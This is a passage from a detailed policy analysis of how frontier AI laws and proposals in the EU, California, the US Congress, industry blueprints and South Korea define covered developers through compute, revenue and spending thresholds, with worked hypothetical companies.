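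Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, and then uses 2 × 10^25 for another round of general training with new text. The reinforcement learning counts because the bill names it. The last round counts only if it is fine-tuning or a substantial modification, and it is not a substantial modification because the company still deploys the model in the same way. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP if the last round counts and 9 × 10^25 if it does not, so the company has duties under the bill only if the last round is fine-tuning.

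The definition also causes a problem for release reports. A laboratory could train a covered model further, make it much better at hacking, and replace the old version inside the same product. It could then argue that it had neither deployed a new model nor changed how it deployed the old one. The Under Secretary must publish criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days, but they must fit the statutory definition. Separate terms for training and deployment would solve the problem.

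Release reports also create a problem for developers in the lowest tier. Every frontier developer must include each assessment of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its safety framework, the results, and any other steps it took under that framework, but only large developers need a framework. A small developer could reasonably write "none", though a cautious lawyer might worry that a report without an assessment is incomplete and risks a fine that could grow by $1 million a day. California avoided this by requiring risk summaries from large developers only.

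The clause also discourages small companies from writing a framework. A start-up that writes one voluntarily has to publish the assessments it makes under that framework, while a competitor without one can leave that part blank. Biden's 2023 order had a similar effect, because it required companies to report test results but did not require them to test. The sponsors could limit these items to large developers, as California did, or require a short assessment from everybody.

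Finally, many cross-references point to subsections that do not exist. The bill numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, but several clauses refer to them by letter. The definition of a frontier developer, for instance, relies on compute specifications in "subsection (l)", and the update clause lets the Under Secretary raise the figures in subsections "(l)", "(o)" and "(v)" of the definitions. The letters match the numbered definitions by their position in the alphabet. The twelfth letter is l, and definition 12 is "frontier model", while o and v correspond to definitions 15 and 22, which cover the large and very large developer. The sponsors probably changed the format of the list without updating the references.

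Courts usually correct errors this obvious, so a company is unlikely to escape the law because of them. A company challenging a new threshold could still argue that the Under Secretary was changing a number in a provision that does not exist. Another error is more serious. The list of top-tier duties that carry a fine includes subsection (k) of the verification section, which lets state Attorneys General opt in and places no duty on developers. The list omits subsection (l), which contains the duty to keep records, so a very large developer that destroyed its assessment reports might owe no fine under that section.

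### Which state laws would give way

Section 9 would bar states and cities from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. This displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws targeted.

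States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate companies that use AI systems, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue, because it relies on general laws about public nuisance and unfair competition. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they fall outside the three areas.

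The June draft would have displaced any state law that specifically regulated the development of AI models, but only for three years. Trahan's office told Saxena that this would have included California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The July bill sets no end date for displacing state laws, but it would probably leave AB 2013 in place because it covers disclosure about training only where the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk.

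The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean any obligation that the federal law does not contain, or only those that a state adopts after the federal law takes effect. On the second reading, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would survive, which the sponsors plainly did not intend. A court might consult the summary to settle the meaning, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by deleting "new".

A larger problem is that the ban on state laws covers more companies than the federal duties do. The federal duties apply above 10^26 FLOP, but section 9 protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. If Illinois required incident reports from a company whose specialised biology model took 10^24 FLOP to train, section 9 would probably block the requirement, and the FRONTIER Act would require nothing from that company. Each increase in the compute threshold would widen this gap, because companies no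 longer covered by the federal duties would still be exempt from state laws. Limiting section 9 to developers that the federal law covers would close the gap.

### Critics, supporters and the rewrite

The June draft had few firm supporters. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers expected it to fail because some in industry and leaders of the House Democrats' AI task force opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill partly addresses that complaint with emergency orders and a shorter deadline for incident reports, although companies would no longer have to report every failure of a model's safeguards. Subramanyam called it "not perfect" but supported it as a first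 step that could pass.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about preemption. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, wants a single standard and argues that differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses. That argument is weaker for this bill than for AI law in general, because few small businesses train models above 10^26 FLOP. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers far more laws than section 9 does.

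On the other side, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the same panel in December that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year ban, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year term comes from the June draft, so his objection applies even more strongly to the July bill, whose ban is permanent. But Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is roughly what section 9 covers. His own proposal in Utah would require companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, and section 9 could block both requirements.

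The bill has moved slowly in the House. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), as recorded in September, lists no action since the bill was introduced and referred to committee on the same day. Subramanyam had wanted the committee to amend and vote on the bill that month. Obernolte then hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

The midterm elections changed those plans. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. It would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one. Trahan published an outline on 19 November but had not released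 the full text by 29 November. The July bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

Trahan's outline calls her approach "floor preemption": the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. That can be hard even for an honest judge when the laws have several linked parameters. If the tiers stay as they were in July, Illinois would require an audit from a company that earns $3 billion a year and has spent $400 million on AI in three years, and the federal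 law would not. For a laboratory that earns $200 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI, the federal law would require an audit and Illinois would not, so neither law is stricter overall. A judge who compared them clause by clause could keep Illinois's audit for the first company and apply the federal audit to the second, but developers would still have to follow several sets of rules.

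## Other proposed tests of who is covered

The American statutes and bills described so far all apply only from 10^26 FLOP upward. Several companies and scholars would set a different threshold, and South Korea already has. By August 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Anthropic's blueprint gives exact figures for who must comply, while OpenAI's gives none.

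### Anthropic's two money conditions

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 10 June, would apply to any company that develops models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Anthropic's test joins its revenue and spending thresholds with "or", so a company needs to meet only one of them. A laboratory with a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model that earns $100 million a year and spends $1.5 billion on research would have the full set of duties under this test, but California puts it in the lower tier. A company that earned $700 million and spent $300 million on research would also qualify under Anthropic's test, through its revenue. The FRONTIER Act joins its revenue and spending tests with "and", so it would leave this second company in its lowest tier.

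Anthropic's test counts only AI revenue, so a company's other sales would not count toward the threshold. Under SB 53, a supermarket chain with $30 billion in sales becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it starts one general-purpose training run above 10^26 FLOP, whereas under Anthropic's test it would have no duties until its AI business or AI research became large. Accountants would have to separate AI revenue from other revenue, however, and the framework does not define "AI-derived". If a search company's model writes the answers that appear beside its advertisements, some of the advertising income arguably counts. This ambiguity matters less for a large search company, which would probably meet the spending condition anyway by spending more than $1 billion on AI research. The scope provision also leaves out affiliates, so a statute based on it would need a rule against training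 models in one subsidiary and selling them through another.

Anthropic's compute figure is a tenth of California's, yet it would reach very few companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta, so the lower figure mainly adds models from the same developers. Under Anthropic's framework, the developer of a 5 × 10^25 FLOP model, which SB 53 leaves out, would have to publish its test results if the model was materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones in any of four risk areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. This closes much of the gap that a 10^26 threshold leaves for efficient successors to large models.

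Anthropic's framework would exempt some smaller developers that SB 53 covers. Under SB 53, a start-up with a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model, $40 million of revenue and $200 million of research spending must at least report critical safety incidents. Anthropic's framework has no lower tier, so the same start-up would have no duties. Anthropic concedes that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and it suggests adding a capability threshold later. It also wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and it does not limit the agency to raising the figures.

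Anthropic has its own reasons to want such a law. When it backed SB 53, it cited competitive pressure on safety programmes, and binding its four or so main rivals would ease that pressure. The Next Web also mentions Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public, its court fight with the Pentagon and the negotiations in Congress about overriding state laws.

### The power to block a model

Anthropic's framework would cover few companies but give the government strong powers over them. Within six months of enactment, each company would have to start using an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of its latest risk report and say whether the company had judged the danger correctly. Anthropic offers lawmakers a set of options for stopping an unsafe model. In October it circulated a draft bill in Congress that chose among these options, according to a Politico report summarised in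 CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

| | June framework | October draft bill, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Danger that justifies blocking | A "significant risk" of catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion of damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Other grounds | Missing reports, an unqualified evaluator, or an evaluator without enough time or access | None reported |
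| Who gives the order | An agency or a court, as lawmakers prefer | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Other federal agencies | No provision | May not suspend a model |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a law at least as strong as the framework | Overrides some, on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

Imminence is the most restrictive addition. An evaluator who found that a model could probably help a novice make a pathogen, but knew of nobody trying, might report a significant risk and still be unable to call it imminent. The missing grounds also matter, since under the June menu an agency could stop a company's next release because its evaluator had been refused access, without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

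The framework came out two days before the Commerce Department's letter that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The October ban on action by other agencies seems to be a response to that episode, but it would not have prevented the withdrawal, because the letter came from Commerce. The requirement to persuade a judge might have prevented it, but only if it also applied to export controls, and the published accounts are unclear on whether it does.

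Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. The draft is weaker in emergencies, since the House bill would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model without first asking a court. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports the plan to override state laws alongside Anthropic's June statement that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". These are compatible if the draft counts as strong. It would let the government block models, a power no state law contains, but this power is narrower than the broadest option Anthropic had offered four months earlier. Who the draft covers is also unclear. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes its scope only by citing the June figures.

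### OpenAI's blueprint without figures

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) contains no compute, revenue or spending threshold. OpenAI asks Congress to start from the three state laws, including Illinois's requirement of a yearly audit for large developers, and then to override state laws on the same risks. It also proposes a compulsory test before release for "the most capable frontier models", run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that already tests models by agreement with developers. Outside organisations would regularly assess developers above "specified capability thresholds".

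CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI would so get a single national rule and still make the final decision on its own releases. OpenAI says it targets only the most capable systems to avoid barriers for start-ups and researchers.

A capability threshold would address the main objection to compute thresholds, since it would cover a model that was cheap to train but good at designing toxins and exempt an expensive one that wasn't. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it would also give developers an incentive to avoid investigating dangerous properties. If a law covered every model that scored above 60 on a biology test, a company that never ran the test could say it had no reason to think it was covered. Lawmakers could require a wider group of companies to run the test, but they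 would then need another threshold, probably compute, to define that group.

Defining the category as "the most capable" models avoids this difficulty by ranking models against each other, but a model could then drop out even though its own abilities had not changed. For example, a model that could help with a cyberattack in 2027 would no longer be covered by 2028 if enough better models had appeared.

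In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) reviews OpenAI's blueprint of the same title provision by provision. She argues that the promise to protect start-ups depends on where the undefined threshold sits and who pays for compliance. If a start-up had to buy an audit and pass a federal test as soon as it reached the top tier, the rules could entrench incumbents. She also worries that Congress could override state laws such as SB 53 before the federal replacement works. Congress can override them in a day, but methods for measuring loss of control or AI systems' ability to improve themselves do not yet exist.

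### Regulating companies and ignoring model size

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want the trigger to depend on the model at all. They compare AI with medicines and banks. Regulators approve a drug as a product because a pill does not usually become more dangerous through anything the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. Regulators supervise banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is closer to banking because a developer keeps changing its models, the tools they can use and the safeguards around them, and a fault in one can spread to the others.

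A rule about single models can miss dangers that come from using models together. For example, a developer might have a very capable agent that knows nothing secret about biological weapons and a much weaker model that does. Each might look acceptable when tested separately. Whether they can be used together depends on the company's internal controls.

A company trigger also removes the need to define a new model. This definition is a problem for the FRONTIER Act, because its release reports depend on what counts as a "substantial modification". Ball and Ramakrishnan would have a covered company disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying. The company would make an extra disclosure when it made a decision likely to add substantial capability or risk, whatever it called the result.

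They respond to two objections. The first is that a company might split its research budget among several legal entities. They reply that courts and regulators already deal with this in other fields, for example through the common-control tests in banking law, and that an artificial split would be easy to notice with so few companies at the frontier. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. They admit that they have no "very good answer" to this, but they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure and warn that strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty.

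That concession weakens the case for dropping compute. Suppose a company with a total AI budget of $300 million a year trains a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model. The company falls below their sample threshold of $1 billion a year, so it would have no duties, whereas the state laws would at least require it to report incidents. A spending test alone would cover a high-spending laboratory with an efficient model, which a compute test misses, but it would miss a low-spending laboratory with a large model. Joining the two tests with "or" would cover both. Ball and Ramakrishnan see such combinations as an intermediate step towards a test based more fully on the company.

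### A user count and a research budget in one draft statute

The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) turns the company-based approach into a draft federal law. It contains no compute figure, and its two tests lead to two separate duties.

The first test is based on the number of users. A developer must publish a "model behavior specification", a document on how its systems should behave, if minors may foreseeably use its products and it has averaged at least 25 million monthly users in the United States over twelve months. A developer of a language model designed mainly for children must publish one whatever its size.

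A test based on user numbers measures how many people a model reaches, which cannot be inferred from training compute. It would cover a popular app built on a small model, so it suits duties concerned with everyday behaviour and the protection of children. It would suit catastrophic risk badly, because it would miss a model that stays inside a laboratory and has no outside users.

Averaging also delays the duty. Suppose an app gains 5 million monthly users every month from its launch. Its twelve-month average is 22.9 million in the tenth month and 27.5 million in the eleventh, when it has 55 million monthly users. The developer then has 120 days to publish. Ball counts people who start an "authenticated session" or connect directly to the developer's system, so a chatbot that needs no login could have far more users than would be counted under the law.

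Under the second test, which concerns severe harm, a developer that has spent $1 billion on frontier AI research over the preceding 36 months must publish a safety and security framework. The developer states which models and training runs the framework covers and justifies any exclusions, so no model is automatically excluded for being small. The FRONTIER Act later used the same figure and period for its middle tier.

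The timing rule is weaker. If a company crosses the line after the law takes effect, its framework is due 120 days after its audited accounts first recognise the spending. If a private company with yearly audits crossed the line in February 2027 and received that year's audited accounts at the end of March 2028, its framework would be due in late July 2028, about 17 months after it crossed. A compute threshold, by contrast, can apply on the first day of training.

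In the opening findings of his draft, Ball treats negligence law as better suited to AI than licensing or fixed regulations, and he aims to spare small businesses. The draft would also bar states for three years from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in four areas, one of which is disclosure, including of safety assessments. That would probably have suspended much of SB 53. The FRONTIER Act's clause on state laws uses the same phrase, and the meaning of "new" is just as uncertain there.

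### South Korea's three joined conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The act requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a risk-management system and send the results to the science minister. The government's decree under the act defines which models these are. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a model must meet three conditions together:

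- its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP in total to train it;
- it applies cutting-edge AI technology;
- it is likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights.

Kim Kyeong-man, the ministry official in charge of AI policy, told reporters that no AI system in Korea or abroad met the criteria and that the duty was a precaution for much more powerful future systems, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026). By contrast, SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"* reported that about 1,800 of the country's roughly 2,500 AI companies fall under some other part of the act.

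It is hard to tell which condition led to the exclusion. Outside estimates of GPT-4.5's compute fall on both sides of 10^26 FLOP, and OpenAI had released that model well before the ministry spoke. The ministry may have relied on the lower estimates, or it may have thought that such models met the compute condition but failed one of the other two. A developer with a new 2 × 10^26 FLOP model needs to know which explanation is right.

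The extra conditions exempt harmless models without any paperwork, which a compute threshold alone cannot do, but they make it impossible for developers to work out for themselves whether the law covers their models. A developer can count its FLOP, but the meaning of "cutting-edge" changes whenever a competitor releases a model, and a model's impact on rights depends on how people later use it. The word "likely" also suits everyday effects better than rare disasters, because a model with a 1 per cent chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack is not likely to do so.

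The act uses clearer tests for a much smaller duty. A foreign AI company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if, in the previous year, it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million), AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million), or an average of more than a million daily Korean users over the last three months of the year. The company can check all three from its own records.

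Enforcement is light for now. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported a grace period of at least a year and fines of at most 30 million won (about $20,300) for companies that ignore an order to correct a breach. Officials called the safety duty a world first, although the EU's duties had applied since August 2025 and SB 53 had taken effect three weeks earlier. The government mainly wanted to promote the industry, and Kim said over 80 per cent of the act's provisions serve that purpose.

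Because all three conditions must hold, the ministry cannot cover a dangerous model below 10^26 FLOP, whereas the European Commission can do so by designation. To change this, ten members of parliament led by Kim Seong-won proposed an amendment on 3 August that would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. It was one of nine amendments introduced in about six weeks, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.

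## Five hypothetical developers under each law

A company can have every duty under one of these texts and none under another, because each text combines compute, revenue, spending and cost differently. Five invented companies show where the results differ. Assume that the EU's AI Act, SB 1047, SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's June framework all apply as written, although Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. Each company operates in California and the EU with a general-purpose language model. Compute costs $3.60 per chip-hour, the price at which 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million.

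| Company | Model | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Its own, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $40 million | $1.5 billion |
| Distiller | A small one, trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP on the outputs of another company's 3 × 10^26 FLOP model | $60 million | $90 million |
| Fine-tuner | Another company's open 3 × 10^26 FLOP model, plus 2 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning | $150 million | $240 million |
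| Retailer | Its own, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | $270 billion, almost none from AI | $400 million |
| Laboratory | Its own, with 7 × 10^25 FLOP in the main training run and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | $1.8 billion, all from AI | $1.5 billion |

If revenue and spending are the same in each of the three years, the results are as follows.

| | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
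|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Upper tier | Covered | Lower tier | Lowest tier | Not covered |
| Distiller | Lower tier, possibly upper | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Fine-tuner | Not covered, if it can estimate the original's compute | Not covered; the original developer is responsible | Not covered | Unclear, probably not covered | Not covered |
| Retailer | Upper tier, if the model is on the EU market | Covered | Upper tier | Lowest tier | Probably not covered |
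| Laboratory | Upper tier | Unclear | Upper tier | Middle tier | Covered |

### The start-up

The AI Act has no revenue or cost threshold. The start-up's compute is twenty times the upper threshold, so its model is "presumed to have high-impact capabilities" and the company has to test it. SB 1047 would also have covered the start-up, because the bill applied to a model above 10^26 FLOP "the cost of which exceeds one hundred million dollars", and this one cost $200 million.

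Under SB 53, the start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one. The upper tier in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars". The middle tier of the FRONTIER Act requires both revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months. The start-up exceeds the spending threshold by $500 million but falls $10 million short of the revenue threshold, so it needs neither a safety framework nor an auditor.

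Anthropic's framework would cover the start-up if it "spend[s] more than $1 billion per year on AI research and development". If it spent $500 million in each of three years, it would stay below the threshold and have no duties under the framework. But few start-ups spend evenly, and if this one spent $100 million, then $300 million, then $1.1 billion, it would exceed the threshold in the third year with the same total spending. This assumes that "per year" refers to the latest year rather than an average, which the framework does not specify.

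### The distiller

In the EU, the distiller's result depends on how much text the larger model generated for it. The European Commission excludes "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" from its count, so the larger model's 3 × 10^26 FLOP do not count. But if the distiller keeps its training data private, it has to include "the forward passes used to generate the data, including discarded data". A forward pass runs the model once to process a token and takes about two operations per weight.

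Suppose the larger model uses a trillion weights per token and generates 1.1 trillion tokens for the distiller. That takes about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, just inside the upper tier. The guidelines make no exception for passes that run on another company's servers. A distiller that buys access to a closed model may not know how many weights the model has, and would have to guess.

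The other four texts do not cover the distiller, because its compute is below Anthropic's 10^25 threshold and far below 10^26. SB 1047 extended the original developer's responsibility to "covered model derivatives", but it defined every kind of derivative as a copy of the model, and a distilled model shares no weights with the larger one. The FRONTIER Act deals with distillation only after an emergency order against the larger model, and an order would not bind an unconnected company. Anthropic's framework would create channels for covered developers to report "distillation attacks", so the larger model's developer could report the distiller to the government, although the distiller would have no duties.

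### The fine-tuner

The fine-tuner uses about 7 per cent of the original model's compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes a provider if it uses more than a third, which here is 10^26 FLOP. If it cannot know or estimate the original's compute, the threshold falls to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the fine-tuner's compute is six times that. But a rough estimate is enough if it shows that training the original took at least 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Anyone can count the weights of an open model. If there are a trillion, the Commission's formula gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP for 10 trillion training tokens, so the fine-tuner only has to show that the original was trained on at least that many.

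The one-third figure is only indicative, so a company that used much less compute to remove an open model's safeguards could still become a provider if the removal significantly changed the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk".

SB 1047 would have covered companies that fine-tuned with compute "equal to or greater than three times 10^25" operations at a cost above $10 million. The fine-tuner spends $20 million but uses less compute than the threshold. Its version would have been a derivative of the original model, so the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to stop it from causing critical harm.

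SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both add fine-tuning compute to that of the original training run, which brings the modified model to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. They differ on whose compute makes a company a frontier developer. SB 53 counts the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the fine-tuner itself has used only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so SB 53 does not cover it.

The US House of Representatives' bill omits those words. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power that meets the technical specifications". The fine-tuner is not covered if "using" refers to the entity's own compute, but if it refers to the model's total compute, the fine-tuner is a frontier developer, and so is a hobbyist who spends $300 adjusting the same weights. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan leaves this unclear because it defines a frontier developer as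 any entity that has trained "such a model". A court would probably prefer the narrow reading, because the broad one would expose hobbyists to fines of up to $1 million a day. Adding California's phrase would remove the doubt.

The fine-tuner's own 2 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds Anthropic's compute threshold. Only the money tests exempt the fine-tuner, which earns $50 million and spends $80 million a year.

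### The retailer

The retailer has the heaviest duties under SB 53, because the law counts all of its revenue. SB 1047 would have covered it too, given its training cost of $120 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, it easily exceeds the top tier's revenue threshold but has spent only $400 million on AI, so it is in the lowest tier.

In the EU, the result depends on how the retailer uses the model. If it offers the model to customers in a chatbot, the model is on the market. If only staff use it, the Commission counts it as on the market when the internal processes are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or when they affect people's rights in the EU. Running warehouses or screening job applicants would probably qualify. Drafting internal memos probably would not, in which case the retailer would have no duties for the model, even though it is at twelve times the upper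 threshold.

Under Anthropic's framework, the result depends on the phrase "AI-derived revenue", which the framework does not define. If the retailer's model recommends products to shoppers and the resulting sales count as AI-derived, those sales need to make up only 0.6 per cent of the retailer's $90 billion annual revenue to exceed $500 million. A drafter who wanted to exclude retailers would have to limit the term to income from selling AI products or access to models.

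### The laboratory

The laboratory's main training run alone uses seven times the EU's and Anthropic's compute thresholds, so reinforcement learning doesn't affect whether it passes them. The other three texts set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. If reinforcement learning compute counts, the laboratory passes that threshold three-quarters of the way through that stage.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both explicitly count reinforcement learning, so the laboratory's total is 1.1 × 10^26. With $600 million of revenue a year, it is in SB 53's upper tier, and its three-year totals put it in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier.

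The start date of the duties is less certain. Suppose the laboratory had planned to stop at 9 × 10^25 FLOP but extended the reinforcement learning because the results were good. Under SB 53, it becomes a frontier developer when it decides to continue, because from then on it "intends to use" enough compute. The FRONTIER Act has no such phrase, so its duties could begin when the total passes 10^26 or, retroactively, when training started.

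The uncertainty could affect incident reports. Suppose hackers copy the weights when training has used 9 × 10^25 operations. The FRONTIER Act requires a report when somebody steals a frontier model's weights. One reasonable reading is that no report is required here, because the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Another is that a report is required, because the bill covers a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which implies that an unfinished model can be one.

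SB 1047 applied to a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, but it had no rule for counting them and did not specify whether reinforcement learning was part of training. Its definition of fine-tuning does not settle the question, because it applies only to a model that is already covered, and the laboratory's model was not covered when the reinforcement learning began. If the reinforcement learning counts as training, the bill covers the model, which cost $110 million. Otherwise it belongs to no category and the total stays at 7 × 10^25. The first reading seems better, since the second would let a company add unlimited reinforcement learning without being covered. But the bill required a safety protocol and a shutdown capability before training began, so a laboratory that changed its plan midway would have missed that deadline before it knew the bill applied.

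### Changing one number at a time

Each row of the next table changes one fact about one company, except the last row, which changes the price of compute for all of them.

| Change | Results that change | Why the others stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up earns $51 million over three years, not $40 million | FRONTIER Act: lowest to middle tier | SB 53 and Anthropic's framework require more than $500 million in a year; the others ignore revenue |
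| Start-up spends $3.3 billion over three years, not $1.5 billion | Anthropic: not covered to covered | Its revenue is still too low for the FRONTIER Act's middle tier |
| Distiller earns $10 billion a year | None | Its compute is too low under every text with a revenue test |
| Distiller's own training run takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | EU: upper tier for certain | The US laws and bills start at 10^26; the distiller fails Anthropic's money tests |
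| Fine-tuner uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP, not 2 × 10^25 | SB 1047: becomes the developer of a new covered model | The EU threshold for this model is 10^26, as is SB 53's |
| Retailer earns $900 million a year, not $90 billion | None | It is still above $500 million under SB 53; its AI spending keeps it in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier |
| Retailer spends $1 billion on AI over three years | FRONTIER Act: lowest to middle tier | SB 53 ignores spending; Anthropic's test is $1 billion in a year |
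| Retailer's model takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP, not 1.2 × 10^26 | SB 1047, SB 53 and FRONTIER Act: no duties | The model is still above the EU threshold; Anthropic's money tests decide |
| Retailer's model only forecasts demand | EU, SB 53 and FRONTIER Act: no duties | SB 1047 and Anthropic's framework do not require a model to be general-purpose |
| Laboratory's reinforcement learning takes 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, not 4 × 10^25 | SB 53 and FRONTIER Act: no duties; SB 1047: clearly not covered | The main run alone exceeds the EU's and Anthropic's thresholds |
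| Compute costs $2.90 per chip-hour when training starts | SB 1047: retailer and laboratory not covered | No other text uses the price of compute |

The retailer's revenue could fall by 99 per cent without changing any result, but with an extra $11 million over three years, the start-up would have to write a framework and hire an auditor. Large sums also make no difference when a company fails another condition. The start-up could spend $100 billion on AI and stay in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier, as long as it earned no more than $50 million.

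At $1.70 per chip-hour, the start-up's run would have cost $94 million, so the start-up would also have fallen outside SB 1047. The fine-tuner's work would have cost $9.4 million, too little for its version to count as a fine-tuned derivative, which required a cost above $10 million under the bill. Cheaper compute would have ended the original developer's explicit responsibility for the modified copy without making the fine-tuner responsible for it.

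The duties also depend on who trained the larger model. Suppose the distiller had trained it and earned enough to meet every money test. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, it would have duties for the larger model but still none for the small one. Anthropic's framework requires a risk report every six months on "all models the developer serves externally", so the report would have to cover the small model too. The EU result is unclear. The Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to separate one model from the next. The small model could therefore fall in the upper tier with the larger one.

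### The gaps between the laws

Of the five texts, only the AI Act and SB 53 are in force, so a gap in one matters less when the other fills it. The start-up must test its model under the AI Act but not under SB 53. If it sold only to Americans, it could release a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model with a report of seven basic facts and no safety assessment. The FRONTIER Act would not require a safety assessment either.

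The most serious gap is in coverage of the distiller. The four American texts do not cover it, and the AI Act gives it only the lower tier's duties, which include no testing, unless generating the larger model's output takes its compute above 10^25 FLOP. Its model may be nearly as capable as one subject to the full duties under all five texts. The Commission could designate the model for the upper tier, but no American official could do the same under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act.

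The gap in responsibility for the fine-tuner's changes is mainly in American law. The Commission justifies the one-third rule on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. SB 1047 also gave the original developer this responsibility, but SB 53 gives it to no one.

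SB 53 also places heavier duties on the retailer than on the start-up, because the retailer's grocery sales give it more revenue. That is the wrong order for a law about catastrophic risk, since the start-up trained the larger model and spent almost four times as much on AI. The FRONTIER Act puts both in its lowest tier, and Anthropic's framework probably exempts both. Dropping the revenue condition from the FRONTIER Act's middle tier would separate them sensibly. The start-up, which spent $1.5 billion on AI, would then need a framework and an audit, but the retailer, which spent $400 million, would not.

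## Counting training compute and changing the threshold

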